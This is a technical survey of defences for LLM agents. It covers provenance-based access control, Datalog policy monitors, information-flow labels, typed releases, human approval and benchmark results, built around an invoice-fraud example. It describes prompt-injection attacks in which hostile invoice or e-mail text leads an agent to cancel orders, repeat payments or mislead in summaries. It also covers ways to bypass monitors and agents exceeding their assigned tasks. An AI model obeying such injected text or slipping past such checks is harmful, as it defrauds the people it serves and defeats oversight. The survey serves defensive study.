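The model in *A Provenance-based Access Control Model for Dynamic Separation of Duties* (Nguyen, Park and Sandhu, 2013) makes access decisions by searching a graph of past actions. In the graph, an action *used* some objects, *generated* others, and was *controlled by* a subject, which is roughly a login session. Nguyen, Park and Sandhu introduced the basic model in 2012, and the 2013 version adds attributes such as the time, the active role and the acting user (the person behind the session).

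The history of Ben's fraud would include these edges:

| From | Edge | To |
|---|---|---|
| payment 88 | generated by | proposal 88 |
| proposal 88 | used, for the account | vendor record, version 12 |
| vendor record, version 12 | generated by | edit 12 |
| edit 12 | controlled by | a session of `payments-agent` |
| edit 12 | acting user | Ben |

A policy can specify a path through the graph as a regular expression over edge types. Here the path from the payment is "generated by, used for the account, generated by, acting user", and it leads to Ben. The policy blocks the approval if the person trying to approve the payment is the one at the end of the path. The session in the fourth row belongs to the agent, but the fifth row still identifies Ben, so the check works despite the service account as long as the acting user is correct.

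Nguyen and colleagues call it trivial to find the acting user from a session, which is reasonable when each person logs in separately. It can be harder when one agent serves a whole department through a shared account, because the agent's software then has to attach the user's verified identity to every edit the agent makes.

The path must also account for records with several versions. If Carla corrects the phone number after Ben's edit, she creates version 13, and the path above leads only to her, so Ben could approve the payment. Following the path through all earlier versions would find Ben, but also everyone else who ever edited the record. A separate history for the account field would avoid both problems.

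The model can also count or add up past actions. In one sample policy, a teaching assistant may grade homework only after reviews with a total weight of at least 3, where a student's review counts as 1 and a designated grader's as 2. A company could set a similar threshold for large payments.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a prototype on simulated homework records. Searching 2,000 edges took 14 to 17 milliseconds. Searching 12,000 took 69 milliseconds when the edges all branched from one object and 718 milliseconds when they formed a long chain of versions. Few vendor records will have thousands of versions, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. The prototype assumes that other software has already captured the history.

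### Requiring an approval in the call's history

The decision point also needs evidence that someone approved the payment. A line in the invoice reading "Approved by Carla" isn't enough. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE (PCAS in an earlier version of the paper) that can require a call's causal history to include an approval from a particular source.

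FORGE builds a graph of messages, tool calls and tool results across all the agents in a system. Its edges link each tool result to the call that produced it, and each model message to every message in its prompt. Before a call runs, FORGE follows these edges backwards to find everything that may have influenced it. It combines this history with facts about the call and the authenticated user, then evaluates a policy written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases.

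Datalog suits this job because its rules can refer to themselves and so follow a chain of any length. With the vendor system supplying the writers, a company could write the rule about Ben like this:

```
Writer(e, p) :- AccountLookup(e, p).
Writer(e, p) :- DependsOn(e, d), Writer(d, p).
Deny(a) :- PayInvoice(a), ApprovedBy(a, p), Writer(a, p).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first line makes person p a writer of event e if e is a lookup that returned an account p had entered. The second makes every writer of e a writer of any event that depends on e. The third blocks a payment if one of its writers also approved it. Ben's name passes from the lookup to the model's message and then to the payment call, where it matches the approver.

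FORGE treats any fact it can't derive as false, so the third line never applies if the vendor system doesn't report a writer. The company then needs another rule to block payments with no known writer. Broad dependencies also bring back the basic planner's false conflicts.

Palumbo and colleagues tested an approval rule on MALADE, a group of agents that assesses whether a type of drug is associated with a health problem. An agent may query drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only if three conditions hold:

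- The query depends on a confirmation returned by the approval tool `register_fda_usage`.
- The confirmation was for the same session of the same agent.
- The user has the role `fda-access`.

A sentence in a document can't satisfy the first condition, because the rule accepts only a result from that tool. The policy engine verifies the user's credentials itself, so the agent can't claim to act for somebody else.

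However, the rule doesn't tie the approval to a particular query, which would be dangerous for payments. If Carla approves one payment, her approval is in the history of every later payment in the same conversation. Palumbo and colleagues describe extra edges in the graph as conservative because they may cause stronger blocking. That is right for a rule that forbids something in a call's history, but extra edges make a rule that requires an approval easier to satisfy. The approval has to identify the payment, for instance with typed fields for the account and the amount.

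It also has to come after the last change to the account. FORGE can enforce that kind of order. In a case study, it blocked a coding agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every recent edit.

### What FORGE prevented in tests

In 15 MALADE runs without FORGE, the agents made 40 queries without approval. FORGE blocked all queries of this kind, and the agents then requested approval and tried again. They reached the right conclusion in all 15 runs with and without FORGE. With FORGE, the average time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. These results show that FORGE can make agents complete an approval step. They are weak evidence about separation of duty, because the rule didn't compare the approver with anybody else and agents could get approval by calling the tool after a refusal.

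Datalog versions of each company's rules raised three models' average success rate on customer-service tasks from 74.7 to 81.5 percent for an airline and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent for a shop. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse on the airline tasks. The median authorization check took less than a millisecond.

Palumbo and colleagues also compared two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Their version of the FIDES policy refuses consequential calls once the context contains untrusted content. Their own policy checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from. All four configurations below also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

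| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Filter that hides irrelevant tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with its own policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

Checking individual arguments nearly doubled the work completed, and security was similar. But the test used AgentDojo's ordinary agent, apparently without the hidden variables that FIDES uses to keep its context trusted. The comparison is therefore more informative about the two policies than about the two complete systems.

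FORGE's guarantee covers only the actions it intercepts, so an agent can bypass FORGE by writing directly to a network socket. A language model can translate a company's written rules into Datalog, but somebody has to check the translation before relying on it.

### Checking the set of tools before a session starts

Another design blocks certain combinations of tools before the agent runs. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a file reader and a web client may each be safe alone but together can leak a document.

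Each tool has a policy that states the most sensitive data it handles, whether it sends data outside the company, whether its data must stay inside, and the network zones where it may run. When an agent requests a set of tools, the system combines their policies by keeping the strictest value for each setting. The session gets the highest sensitivity level, any ban on sending data outside, and only the zones that all the tools share. Adding a tool can therefore never loosen the session's restrictions. The system has to check the whole set rather than pairs of tools, because every pair among three tools can share a zone even when all three have none in common.

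In the default "clearance" mode, every tool must be approved for the highest sensitivity level in the set. The "taint" mode drops this requirement but still prevents tools that handle confidential data from sharing a session with tools that send data outside.

The system keeps a taint state for the whole session, consisting of the highest sensitivity level the agent has encountered and a flag for data that must stay internal. It never lowers the level or clears the flag. If the agent reads salary data with that flag and then calls a cloud upload tool, the system blocks the upload and ends the session.

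Schneider and colleagues counted how many combinations the first check would reject in a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies:

| Combinations | Total | Rejected in clearance mode | Rejected in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| Pairs of tools, counted in both orders | 992 | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Triples of tools | 4,960 | 90.7% | 47.4% |

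Schneider and colleagues point out that these rates depend on how the catalogue classifies its tools. The rates also don't measure how many attacks were stopped or how much work was lost. Still, the catalogue suggests that both modes could block a lot of useful work. Twenty-two of the tools imitate those of a coding agent, yet clearance mode wouldn't let one session both read files and run shell commands. Taint mode allows that pair, but neither mode lets an agent read files and search the web in one session. Schneider and colleagues suggest splitting such work into smaller sessions.

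The runtime check has less supporting evidence, with only three worked scenarios. In the salary example, the first check would have rejected the combination of database and upload tools in either mode, so the session could never have started. All three runtime tests also depend on the flag. If somebody marks a file confidential but forgets to set the flag, the session's sensitivity level rises, yet none of the tests would block an upload.

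This design wouldn't catch Ben either, because its labels contain sensitivity levels, not names. The tools for editing vendor records and approving payments could have the same level, so they could share a session. The company could add a rule against giving both tools to one session, but Ben could edit the record on Monday and approve the payment in a new session on Thursday. To catch him, the system has to store his name with the account number and check it at approval.

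## Restoring trust: narrow types, certificates and approval

Once Ana's agent has read the invoice, its context is untrusted, and a join can't make it trusted again. Kravchenko and colleagues prove for APPA that if a call fails because its data is too untrusted or has too few permitted readers, nothing else the agent reads will make the call pass. With |U| people and |T| trust levels, a label can tighten at most |U| + |T| − 1 times. For Ana, Ben, Carla and the invoice's sender, with two trust levels, that is at most five steps, after which the agent holds untrusted data that nobody may read.

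A usable system therefore needs exceptions. Endorsement raises a value's integrity label, and declassification adds permitted readers. Each exception is also a point of attack, because the policy engine relies on the new label. An attacker who can get the account ending 0092 endorsed doesn't have to bypass the rule about accounts. Designers try to reduce this risk by restricting which values an exception can produce or where the agent can use them.

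### Typed answers and their capacity

In FIDES, the planner can specify the form of the quarantined model's answer, and constrained decoding rules out anything else. Costa and colleagues order the possible forms by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string

FIDES adds a value's type to its label. The type can be a Boolean (true or false), an enum (one item from a fixed list) or a string (free text). A yes-or-no answer about Ana's invoice gets ((U, H), bool), and a free-text answer gets ((U, H), string). A policy can then allow the Boolean in a consequential call and refuse the string.

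An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits:

| Answer | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 2 | 1 bit |
| One item from a list of eight | 8 | 3 bits |
| Last four digits of an account | 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| Amount below 5,000 euros, to the cent | 499,999 | 18.9 bits |
| Free text | unlimited | unlimited |

A narrow type leaves little room for injected instructions, but it protects much less when the answer itself determines a high-stakes action. Suppose Ana says, "Pay Northwind if the goods have arrived," and the planner has the quarantined model check whether the invoice confirms delivery. The answer is only one bit, but a false "yes" sends 4,180 euros. Choosing one of eight folders for the invoice takes three bits, yet the worst outcome is a misfiled document. Capacity measures how many options the attacker has, not how much harm each could do. Ana's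 agent should check delivery in the warehouse's records rather than rely on the invoice.

Several small answers can also combine to convey a larger value. The join of two Boolean labels is still Boolean, so the label doesn't show how many questions the planner has asked. Fourteen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any four-digit number, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. An attacker would need the planner to ask suitable questions, which is unlikely if the planner hasn't read the hostile text. Still, a policy that relies on the one-bit limit should count the answers.

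The same caution applies to secrets. Whether a company is about to be sold fits in a single bit, but declassifying it could be a serious leak.

### A certificate for the invoice amount

PACT's most detailed contracts let a trusted procedure issue a certificate for a value that has failed a check. Fan and colleagues define the certificate as d = (r, s, ρ, τ_max). The contract for `pay_invoice` accepts an amount from an e-mail only if it matches a purchase order, so the certificate could be:

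| Field | Meaning | For Ana's amount |
|---|---|---|
| r | the failed check that it clears | "matches a purchase order" |
| s | the procedure that issues it | the company's order matcher |
| ρ | the argument role it covers | content |
| τ_max | the highest trust level it can give | external |

The matcher finds an order for 4,180 euros and issues the certificate. If the contract's condition counts as one of the amount's obligations, the amount's tag changes like this:

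⟨{e-mail}, external, {match order}⟩ → ⟨{e-mail, order matcher}, external, ∅⟩

The obligation no longer applies, but the e-mail remains among the sources. The new trust level is the lower of τ_max and the level the matcher is allowed to certify. "External" is enough here because the contract requires no more. A contract that required "tool output" would need a higher ceiling. Only a certificate can raise a value's trust in PACT. This certificate doesn't cover the account ending 0092, even though both numbers come from the same invoice, because an account has the role of target.

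The attacker would next try to fool the matcher. If the matcher uses the order number printed on the invoice, the sender can choose any open order with a convenient total. If it doesn't close the order after payment, a second copy of the invoice will pass. The certificate's four fields also don't include the amount or the payment it belongs to, so the surrounding software has to ensure that nobody can apply a certificate issued for 4,180 euros to a later amount.

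Fan and colleagues' controlled test reveals little about how useful certificates are, because contracts with roles had left them no legitimate work to recover.

### Typed releases for one field

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes CXI, a system that ties each exception to one field of one action. Its main example is a coding agent that reads the log of a failed build. The log can contain an attacker's text, but the agent needs it to find the broken file. CXI lets the log settle the file path through a typed release:

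1. The model proposes a path that it found in the log. The path is still untrusted.
2. Trusted code converts the path to a standard form and checks it against a trusted copy of the repository.
3. If the path passes, the code issues a release of type `FilePath` for the field `file_path`.
4. A gate in front of the tool accepts the release in that field and nowhere else.

The log can't set `approval_state` this way. If it contains the word "approved", the gate rejects that value, because an approval needs a separate kind of release, which trusted code issues after finding a genuine approval record. The agent may still quote the log in a comment. If another agent reads the comment and acts on it, the quoted text counts as untrusted again.

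A valid path doesn't make the edit safe, so CXI checks the edit separately. An adapter works out the exact change a patch would make to the current version of the repository, and a validator must authorize it. The gate then binds the fields, the change and a single-use permission for the call into one record, called an action manifest. If anything changes after the check, the record no longer matches and the gate refuses the call. This would prevent a release for one amount from being used for another.

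In 400 test episodes with a coding agent, no field, change or call got past the gate without authorization. The agent's results were mixed:

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 231 |
| Software couldn't parse the model's output | 73 |
| No authorization for the change | 61 |
| Authorized change ran, but the task failed | 35 |

Across all six configurations tested on AgentDojo, 199 of 720 episodes ended in a safe completion. The gate did have unsafe proposals to stop, since models proposed an unauthorized field value in 196 of 300 cases in one adversarial set.

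Another test compared CXI with checking only the format of each call. The format check let through an unauthorized action in all 192 cases. CXI let none through and still admitted the legitimate calls. An attacker's file path can be well formed, so a type is useful only if something also checks the value and restricts where it can go.

These results depend on the policies. If a validator approves a harmful patch, the tests don't count that as a failure of the gate. An audit of the project's own policies, covering 24 tools and other endpoints, initially found 18 problems, including releases with no fixed destination and approvals given as ordinary text. The project corrected them, but a company writing its first policies would probably make similar mistakes.

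### APPA's ways to continue

CXI rejects anything with unknown provenance, which is a problem for a company whose tools have no annotations yet. APPA lets such data into the agent's context with a partial label. The partial label combines an established label for the data APPA can account for with a list of the sources that still lack a label. The agent can keep working until a check needs the missing information.

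At that point, APPA runs a registered procedure called a cast, which assigns the source a label no higher than a fixed ceiling. Suppose Ana's mailbox tool has no annotation. The agent can read and summarize the invoice, but a payment that requires trusted data triggers the mailbox's cast. If the cast's ceiling is "suspicious", even a fooled classifier can't label the invoice trusted. If there is no cast, APPA refuses the payment. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that partial labels are as safe as complete ones, provided that no cast assigns a higher label than a correct annotation would.

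When APPA blocks a call, it also searches for permitted ways to continue:

| Problem | Way to continue | Effect on labels |
|---|---|---|
| A required step hasn't happened | complete the step, such as logging a legal clearance | no improvement |
| The data is too untrusted, or a recipient isn't on its reader list | an authority approves this call | none |
| The data contains private details | a registered tool removes them | the cleaned copy gets a new label |
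| Reading something would taint the context | read it in a separate branch | the main context keeps its label while the branch reads |

An authority can be a fixed rule, a person or another model, and a mandate written in advance limits what the authority may approve. Each approval covers one call with all its arguments filled in. If Carla approves a payment of 4,180 euros to the account ending 7731, the agent can't use her approval to pay the account ending 0092 or to make a second payment. The invoice also stays untrusted, so approving the call is a narrower exception than endorsing the data.

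A branch starts with a copy of the conversation and its label. It can read a hostile page and return only values in a preset format that excludes free text. The page can still make the branch return a false value that fits the format, so Kravchenko and colleagues let the company decide whether such a value counts as trusted. Discarding a branch doesn't reverse actions it has already taken, such as sending an e-mail.

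APPA was tested with three models on two benchmarks. AgentThreatBench has 24 tasks based on a list of agent threats from OWASP, a software security organization. Bench-Corp has 20 office scenarios, including a wire transfer that needs outside approval.

| Benchmark | Episodes with APPA | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | 720 | 64.2–76.7% | 0 |
| Bench-Corp | 600 | 87–91% | 0 |

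With the protections off, attacks on Bench-Corp succeeded 30.0 to 39.5 percent of the time. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88 percent of the Bench-Corp tasks, compared with 35.0 percent without the suggested recovery routes and 56.5 percent without branches. No attack succeeded with either feature removed.

However, the 1,320 episodes repeat only 44 task designs, and Kravchenko and colleagues wrote Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's own mechanisms. Two FIDES configurations completed 36 to 46 percent of Bench-Corp's tasks and let through 26 to 35 percent of attacks. Their policies lacked rules for exact recipients, required steps and outside approvals, which the scenarios were built to test, so these results are weak evidence about FIDES itself.

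### What a person approves

A company can also send a blocked call to a person for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes approving a call from endorsing data. Its agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the planner about labels and policies. Before opening a hidden variable, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse it.

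They give the example of an e-mail with a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential call. If the agent opens the e-mail, the context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the e-mail first, one prompt is enough.

The single prompt also extends trust to more data. The e-mail in their example is harmless, but if an attacker had added an eleventh item, the endorsement would cover that too. Similarly, if Ana endorsed the whole invoice so that the agent could use the amount, the account ending 0092 would also become trusted. Endorsing only the amount would avoid this. Kolluri and colleagues don't offer blanket declassification, because whether someone may share private information depends too much on the situation.

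The person also needs to know what makes the call doubtful. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Some ask only whether to allow the action. With labels, a prompt could show where untrusted data came from and, as Microsoft suggests, who would newly gain access to shared data. For Ana's payment, it might read:

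> Pay 4,180 euros to the account ending 0092?
> This account number comes from an e-mail from outside the company.
> The vendor record for Northwind lists a different account, ending 7731. Ben last edited that record.

Ordinary software should write these lines from the labels, for the same reason that the model must not write the labels. Kolluri and colleagues warn that attackers may try to manipulate what the person sees, but they leave the design of the prompt to future work. The prompt must also go to someone entitled to decide, so it cannot go to Ben if he entered the account.

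### Evidence on approval fatigue

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever is in the script. The reports don't show how often approval worked, because people don't file reports when a prompt prevents damage.

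Users who approve actions automatically may still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. It also cites research showing that people pay less attention to warnings as they see more of them.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested approval on 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group had to approve each action, another saw only those a model had flagged, and a third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never".

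| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts for unrequested actions that users approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model flags actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Even with a prompt for every action, people let through about two in five of the actions they should have stopped. Standing rules reduced prompts but blocked fewer of those actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. The comparison of approval rates in the last column is exploratory, because people with standing rules saw only the actions their rules sent back to them.

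The study took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or accounts, so it can't show how attention declines over weeks of use. Its agent overstepped without being attacked. The prompts described each action but not the origin of its arguments, so the results don't show whether knowing the origin would help people decide.

### How many prompts labels save

Labels can remove a prompt when the policy already permits the call. Kolluri and colleagues counted the prompts in AgentDojo tasks that an agent completed successfully. Their basic agent asked for approval before every consequential call, and the others asked only when a call failed the label policy. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the results were:

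| Agent | Prompts across completed tasks | Tasks completed without any prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

The Prudentia figure is calculated from its reported 2.9-fold reduction compared with the basic agent. Its advantage over FIDES was larger with o4-mini (19.2 prompts compared with 36.8), although it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 percent compared with 75.7). On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, Prudentia needed no prompts, while the basic agent averaged between 1 and 3.65 per task. The user's tasks there were simple, either posting a comment or upvoting a post.

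No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed a person would decide correctly each time. They also left out unsuccessful runs, in which agents often repeated calls the policy had blocked, so real users would see more prompts than the table shows. The policies came from the FIDES experiments, so they didn't check the label on the account. A rule that checked it would bring back some prompts, including the one Ana needs to see.

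Labels also don't catch a model's own mistakes, so a company might require a person to approve large payments even when every argument has the right label.

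## Influence that argument labels do not record

The rules so far check labels on values or on the call that uses them. But data can also influence an agent without appearing in any argument, for instance by changing which tool it calls. Wang and colleagues conclude from recent defences that unsafe behaviour can come from influence as well as from content. Argument labels record content well, but they are much less effective at recording influence.

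### Explicit secrecy and non-interference

Two one-line programs show the difference. Here `h` is secret and anyone can read `l`:

```
l := h + 1
if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 2
```

The first line copies the secret, which is an explicit flow. The second is an implicit flow. Neither of its assignments mentions `h`, but anyone who reads `l` learns whether `h` is zero. Taint trackers, such as those built into Perl and Ruby, follow explicit flows but ignore implicit ones. In *Explicit Secrecy*, Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues worked out what such a tracker guarantees and named the property explicit secrecy. Costa and colleagues show that the labelled planning loop in FIDES can enforce it.

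To state the property, take one run of an agent on stored data d₁, and let g₁ be the combined effect of its steps on that data. Let d₂ be any other store with the same public data but possibly different secrets, written d₁ =_L d₂. Non-interference is the stronger demand that secrets have no effect at all on what the public can see. In the same notation:

- **Explicit secrecy:** g₁(d₁) =_L g₁(d₂). Repeating the same steps on d₂ leaves the same public data.
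- **Non-interference:** g₁(d₁) =_L g₂(d₂), where g₂ is the effect of the steps that the agent would choose on d₂.

Suppose Ana asks the agent to tell Northwind if the company can pay this week. The agent looks up the bank balance, which is secret. It could then quote the balance in an e-mail, or call `send_notice()`, which takes no arguments and sends Northwind a fixed message saying payment is on its way.

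| | Copying the balance | Acting on the balance |
|---|---|---|
| First call | `get_balance()` returns 9,000 euros | `get_balance()` returns 9,000 euros |
| Second call | e-mail: "We have 9,000 euros" | `send_notice()` |
| Label on the text sent | secret | no argument to label |
| FIDES confidentiality rule | deny | allow |
| Same steps, balance of 2,000 euros | e-mail: "We have 2,000 euros" | same notice |
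| Agent's own choice, balance of 2,000 euros | e-mail: "We have 2,000 euros" | no notice |

The e-mail violates both properties, while the notice violates only non-interference. Schoepe and colleagues let the designer decide which parts of a system count as data and which as control. In the table, a value passed between calls counts as data.

The order of calls can reveal information too. If the agent notifies suppliers in order of their unpaid bills, largest first, two suppliers who compare arrival times can tell which of them is owed more, even though no notice mentions an amount.

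A program can satisfy non-interference and still violate explicit secrecy, so explicit secrecy isn't simply a weaker form of non-interference. For example, a program that outputs the secret `h` when `h` is zero, and the constant 0 otherwise, always outputs 0 and reveals nothing. It violates explicit secrecy because one of its paths copies `h` to the output. A taint tracker can therefore refuse a harmless action as well as miss a leak.

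### Why FIDES doesn't enforce non-interference

In FIDES, the call to `send_notice()` carries the label "secret" because the planner had read the balance. The confidentiality rule checks only the arguments, not the label on the call. A rule that checked the call's label would block the notice whatever the balance was, so Northwind would receive nothing.

Costa and colleagues consider non-interference too restrictive because it would essentially mean banning every tool that may write public data once the agent has called a tool that may read secrets. Under that rule, Ana's agent couldn't answer another supplier's question about opening hours after looking up the balance. Costa and colleagues describe explicit secrecy as a practical compromise, already used in web browsers and in TaintDroid, a tool that detects privacy leaks in mobile apps. Their model also leaves out what an observer might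 learn from timing or the length of network packets.

*Causality Laundering* also does not trace influence through the model's internal reasoning, on the grounds that nobody can inspect it. A refusal can convey information, so the paper's Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) records refusals as events in its provenance graph.

Schoepe and colleagues warn that ignoring implicit flows is especially risky with malicious code, because its author can choose flows that the tracker doesn't follow. An agent's planner isn't malicious, but once it has read hostile text, an outsider may influence its choices. Explicit secrecy is therefore a more useful guarantee when hidden variables keep such text from the planner.

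*SPA* would catch the notice, because its plans make every condition explicit and its labels cover those conditions. If the notice tool may receive only public data, SPA rejects the plan whether the balance is 9,000 euros or 2,000.

SPA also rejects the notice Ana wanted Northwind to receive. She would have to check the balance and send the notice herself, or have someone declassify the answer. SPA's tests measured the work lost to all its label checks together, so the amount lost to tracking control context alone is unknown.

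In most agents, the model makes choices internally, without writing down the conditions behind them. A monitor can observe only the run that happened, but non-interference compares that run with one that didn't happen. NeuroTaint uses a judging model to try to estimate the second run after the fact. These queries are small, averaging 457 tokens each according to Cai and colleagues.

### Harmful calls built from trusted values

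The same gap exists for integrity, where labels track untrusted data instead of secret data. Suppose the e-mail with Northwind's invoice also claims that Northwind is closing and asks customers to cancel all open orders. Ana asked only for the invoice to be paid, but the agent looks up the orders in her company's purchasing system and calls `cancel_order("PO-2210")`. The order number comes from a trusted system, so a rule that checks the argument's origin allows the call. PACT's tags describe values and don't record why the agent decided to cancel the order.

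Labelling the call as well as its arguments would help. If the planner read the e-mail, the call is untrusted, and the FIDES rule for consequential actions blocks it. The banking tests by Costa and colleagues give an idea of the cost, because their policies for payments and password changes checked only the call's label. These are completion rates with GPT-4o and no attack:

| Planner | Policies off | Policies on |
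|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES | 65.0% | 52.5% |

Hidden variables make the check much less disruptive, though the model also completes fewer tasks when it has to work with them.

The application can also withhold tools that the task doesn't require, such as `cancel_order` when the task is to pay an invoice, before the agent reads anything. Costa and colleagues tested a filter that has the model choose the necessary tools at the start. It reduced successful attacks on the basic planner from 152 to 20 without any labels. However, a model can leave out a tool that the task turns out to need, and a similar filter also reduced the work completed in the FORGE tests.

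A filter can't help when the harmful call uses the same tool as the task. Text in the invoice might persuade the agent that its first payment failed, leading it to pay the account ending 7731 again. The tool is necessary and the account is correct. Limiting the agent to one payment per purchase order would stop this, but it would need an exception whenever Northwind bills one order in instalments.

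PACT's results on Agent-SafetyBench, a broader benchmark of unsafe agent behaviour, suggest that much unsafe behaviour can fall outside argument rules. PACT blocked 74.7 percent of the unsafe cases and preserved only 39.3 percent of the legitimate work. According to Fan and colleagues, most of the cases it missed involved operating a browser's interface or retrieving information, where controlling arguments addresses only part of the problem.

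### Misleading text in a permitted field

Suppose Ana asks the agent to summarize Northwind's recent e-mails and send the summary to Carla, who is deciding whether to renew the contract. The recipient has to come from Ana, while the message body may draw on the e-mails. Hidden text in one of the e-mails could make the model leave out a price increase. The summary would still reach the right person through the right tool, and its label would correctly mark it as influenced by outsiders, but the label can't show whether that influence made the summary misleading.

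Security tests may not count an attack as successful if it only changes text. With policies on, AgentDojo's automatic checks recorded three successes against FIDES and 14 against a simpler planner that can't open its variables. After inspecting the runs, Costa and colleagues put the real number at zero for both. In some of the cases they discounted across their tests, a policy had blocked the call or deliberately permitted it. In others, the attack had changed some text without changing the agent's plan or leaking secrets. This scoring is reasonable for a defence that protects actions, but a result of zero doesn't mean that the text people read was unaffected.

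Requiring every argument to be trusted would amount to a ban on Carla's summary, because a summary of outside e-mails is never trusted.

The alternative is to check the content. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) does this for a related problem, private information that leaves in an otherwise permitted message. Its system, FlowSeal, intercepts every call that writes or shares something. Ordinary software tracks which protected records are involved and where the text is going. When the text needs checking, a separate model compares it with those records without seeing the agent's conversation. The agent can't skip this step.

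In tests by Shim and colleagues, FlowSeal let through between 0 and 3.3 percent of the protected items. It completed 72.4 percent of ordinary tasks, slightly less than the 75.9 percent completed by the best of the other defences. However, its check still depends on a model's judgement. The threat model excludes prompt injection, so the figures don't measure how well the check works on text written to mislead that model.

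Checking Carla's summary would be harder. FlowSeal's model searches the output for a given set of protected records. A model checking for omissions would have to read the hostile e-mails too, and identify which facts matter for a contract renewal. More simply, ordinary software could add a note that the summary draws on e-mails from outside the company, with links to the originals. Carla would then know to check the price herself, though reading the e-mails would take some of the time the summary was meant to save.

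### Compromised trusted sources

Labels also depend on the company's judgement of its sources, and that judgement can become wrong while the labels stay the same. If an intruder takes over Ben's login and replaces Northwind's account number, the label still marks the new number as trusted and records Ben as its writer. When Carla approves the payment, it also passes the separation-of-duty test.

Labelling the call doesn't help, because the context is still trusted after the agent reads the vendor record. Withholding tools doesn't help either, because the agent needs both the vendor lookup and `pay_invoice`.

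*SPA* considers attackers who control entire third-party tools and can misrepresent what the tools do as well as return false data. It can run a tool in a container with no network access, a read-only file system and a time limit, and it checks that each result has the declared format. These measures limit the direct damage, but a false account number in the right format passes the check. A payment tool that has to contact a bank also can't work without network access. The company's configuration sets the trust level of a tool's output, so that level stays the same after the tool has been compromised.

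Checking the value itself can help if the company compares it with a record the intruder couldn't also change. For Northwind, that could be the account used for the last few payments, kept in a system that Ben's login can't edit. If the number has changed, the company holds the payment until someone confirms the new number with Northwind, using contact details that predate the change. This check would delay payment after every genuine change of bank details, and a new supplier would have no earlier payments to compare.

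Detailed provenance becomes useful again once the company discovers the intrusion. If labels name the exact version of the vendor record, staff can find every payment that relied on the false entry. They can't do this if the labels record only "trusted". Staff also need to find copies of the account number in the agent's memory or in other files, because marking the vendor record as untrusted doesn't change the labels already stored with those copies. Software can recalculate those labels if they include the source names; otherwise the copies remain trusted until someone finds them by hand.

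## What the measurements show about security and lost work

Most published figures on these defences come from the AgentDojo benchmark. A company deciding whether to add labels to Ana's agent would want to know how many attacks the labels stop and how much ordinary work they prevent. Both figures depend heavily on the model, labels and policies that each research team chose.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

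AgentDojo has 97 user tasks set in a simulated office suite (40 tasks), travel service (20), bank (16) and Slack workspace (21). Each test pairs a user task with an "injection task", which is an attacker's goal such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the hostile text sits inside realistic content where outsiders' text would naturally appear, such as the body of an e-mail.

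When the agent stops, ordinary code inspects the simulated workplace, for instance to see whether money has moved. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports that the checks also use the record of tool calls. One check tests whether the agent completed the user's task, and another tests whether the attacker succeeded. Both can happen in the same run, or neither.

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark with 629 pairings and describes its attacks as relatively simple. Later versions of the benchmark have over 900 pairings, so results from different papers don't always cover the same attacks.

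### Attacks on FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, which are now well behind the current ones. Their attacker knows the agent's tools and writes out the calls it should make. These are the successful attacks with GPT-4o, after the team had reviewed them by hand:

| Planner | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | 152 | 0 |
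| Variables that the planner can't open | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

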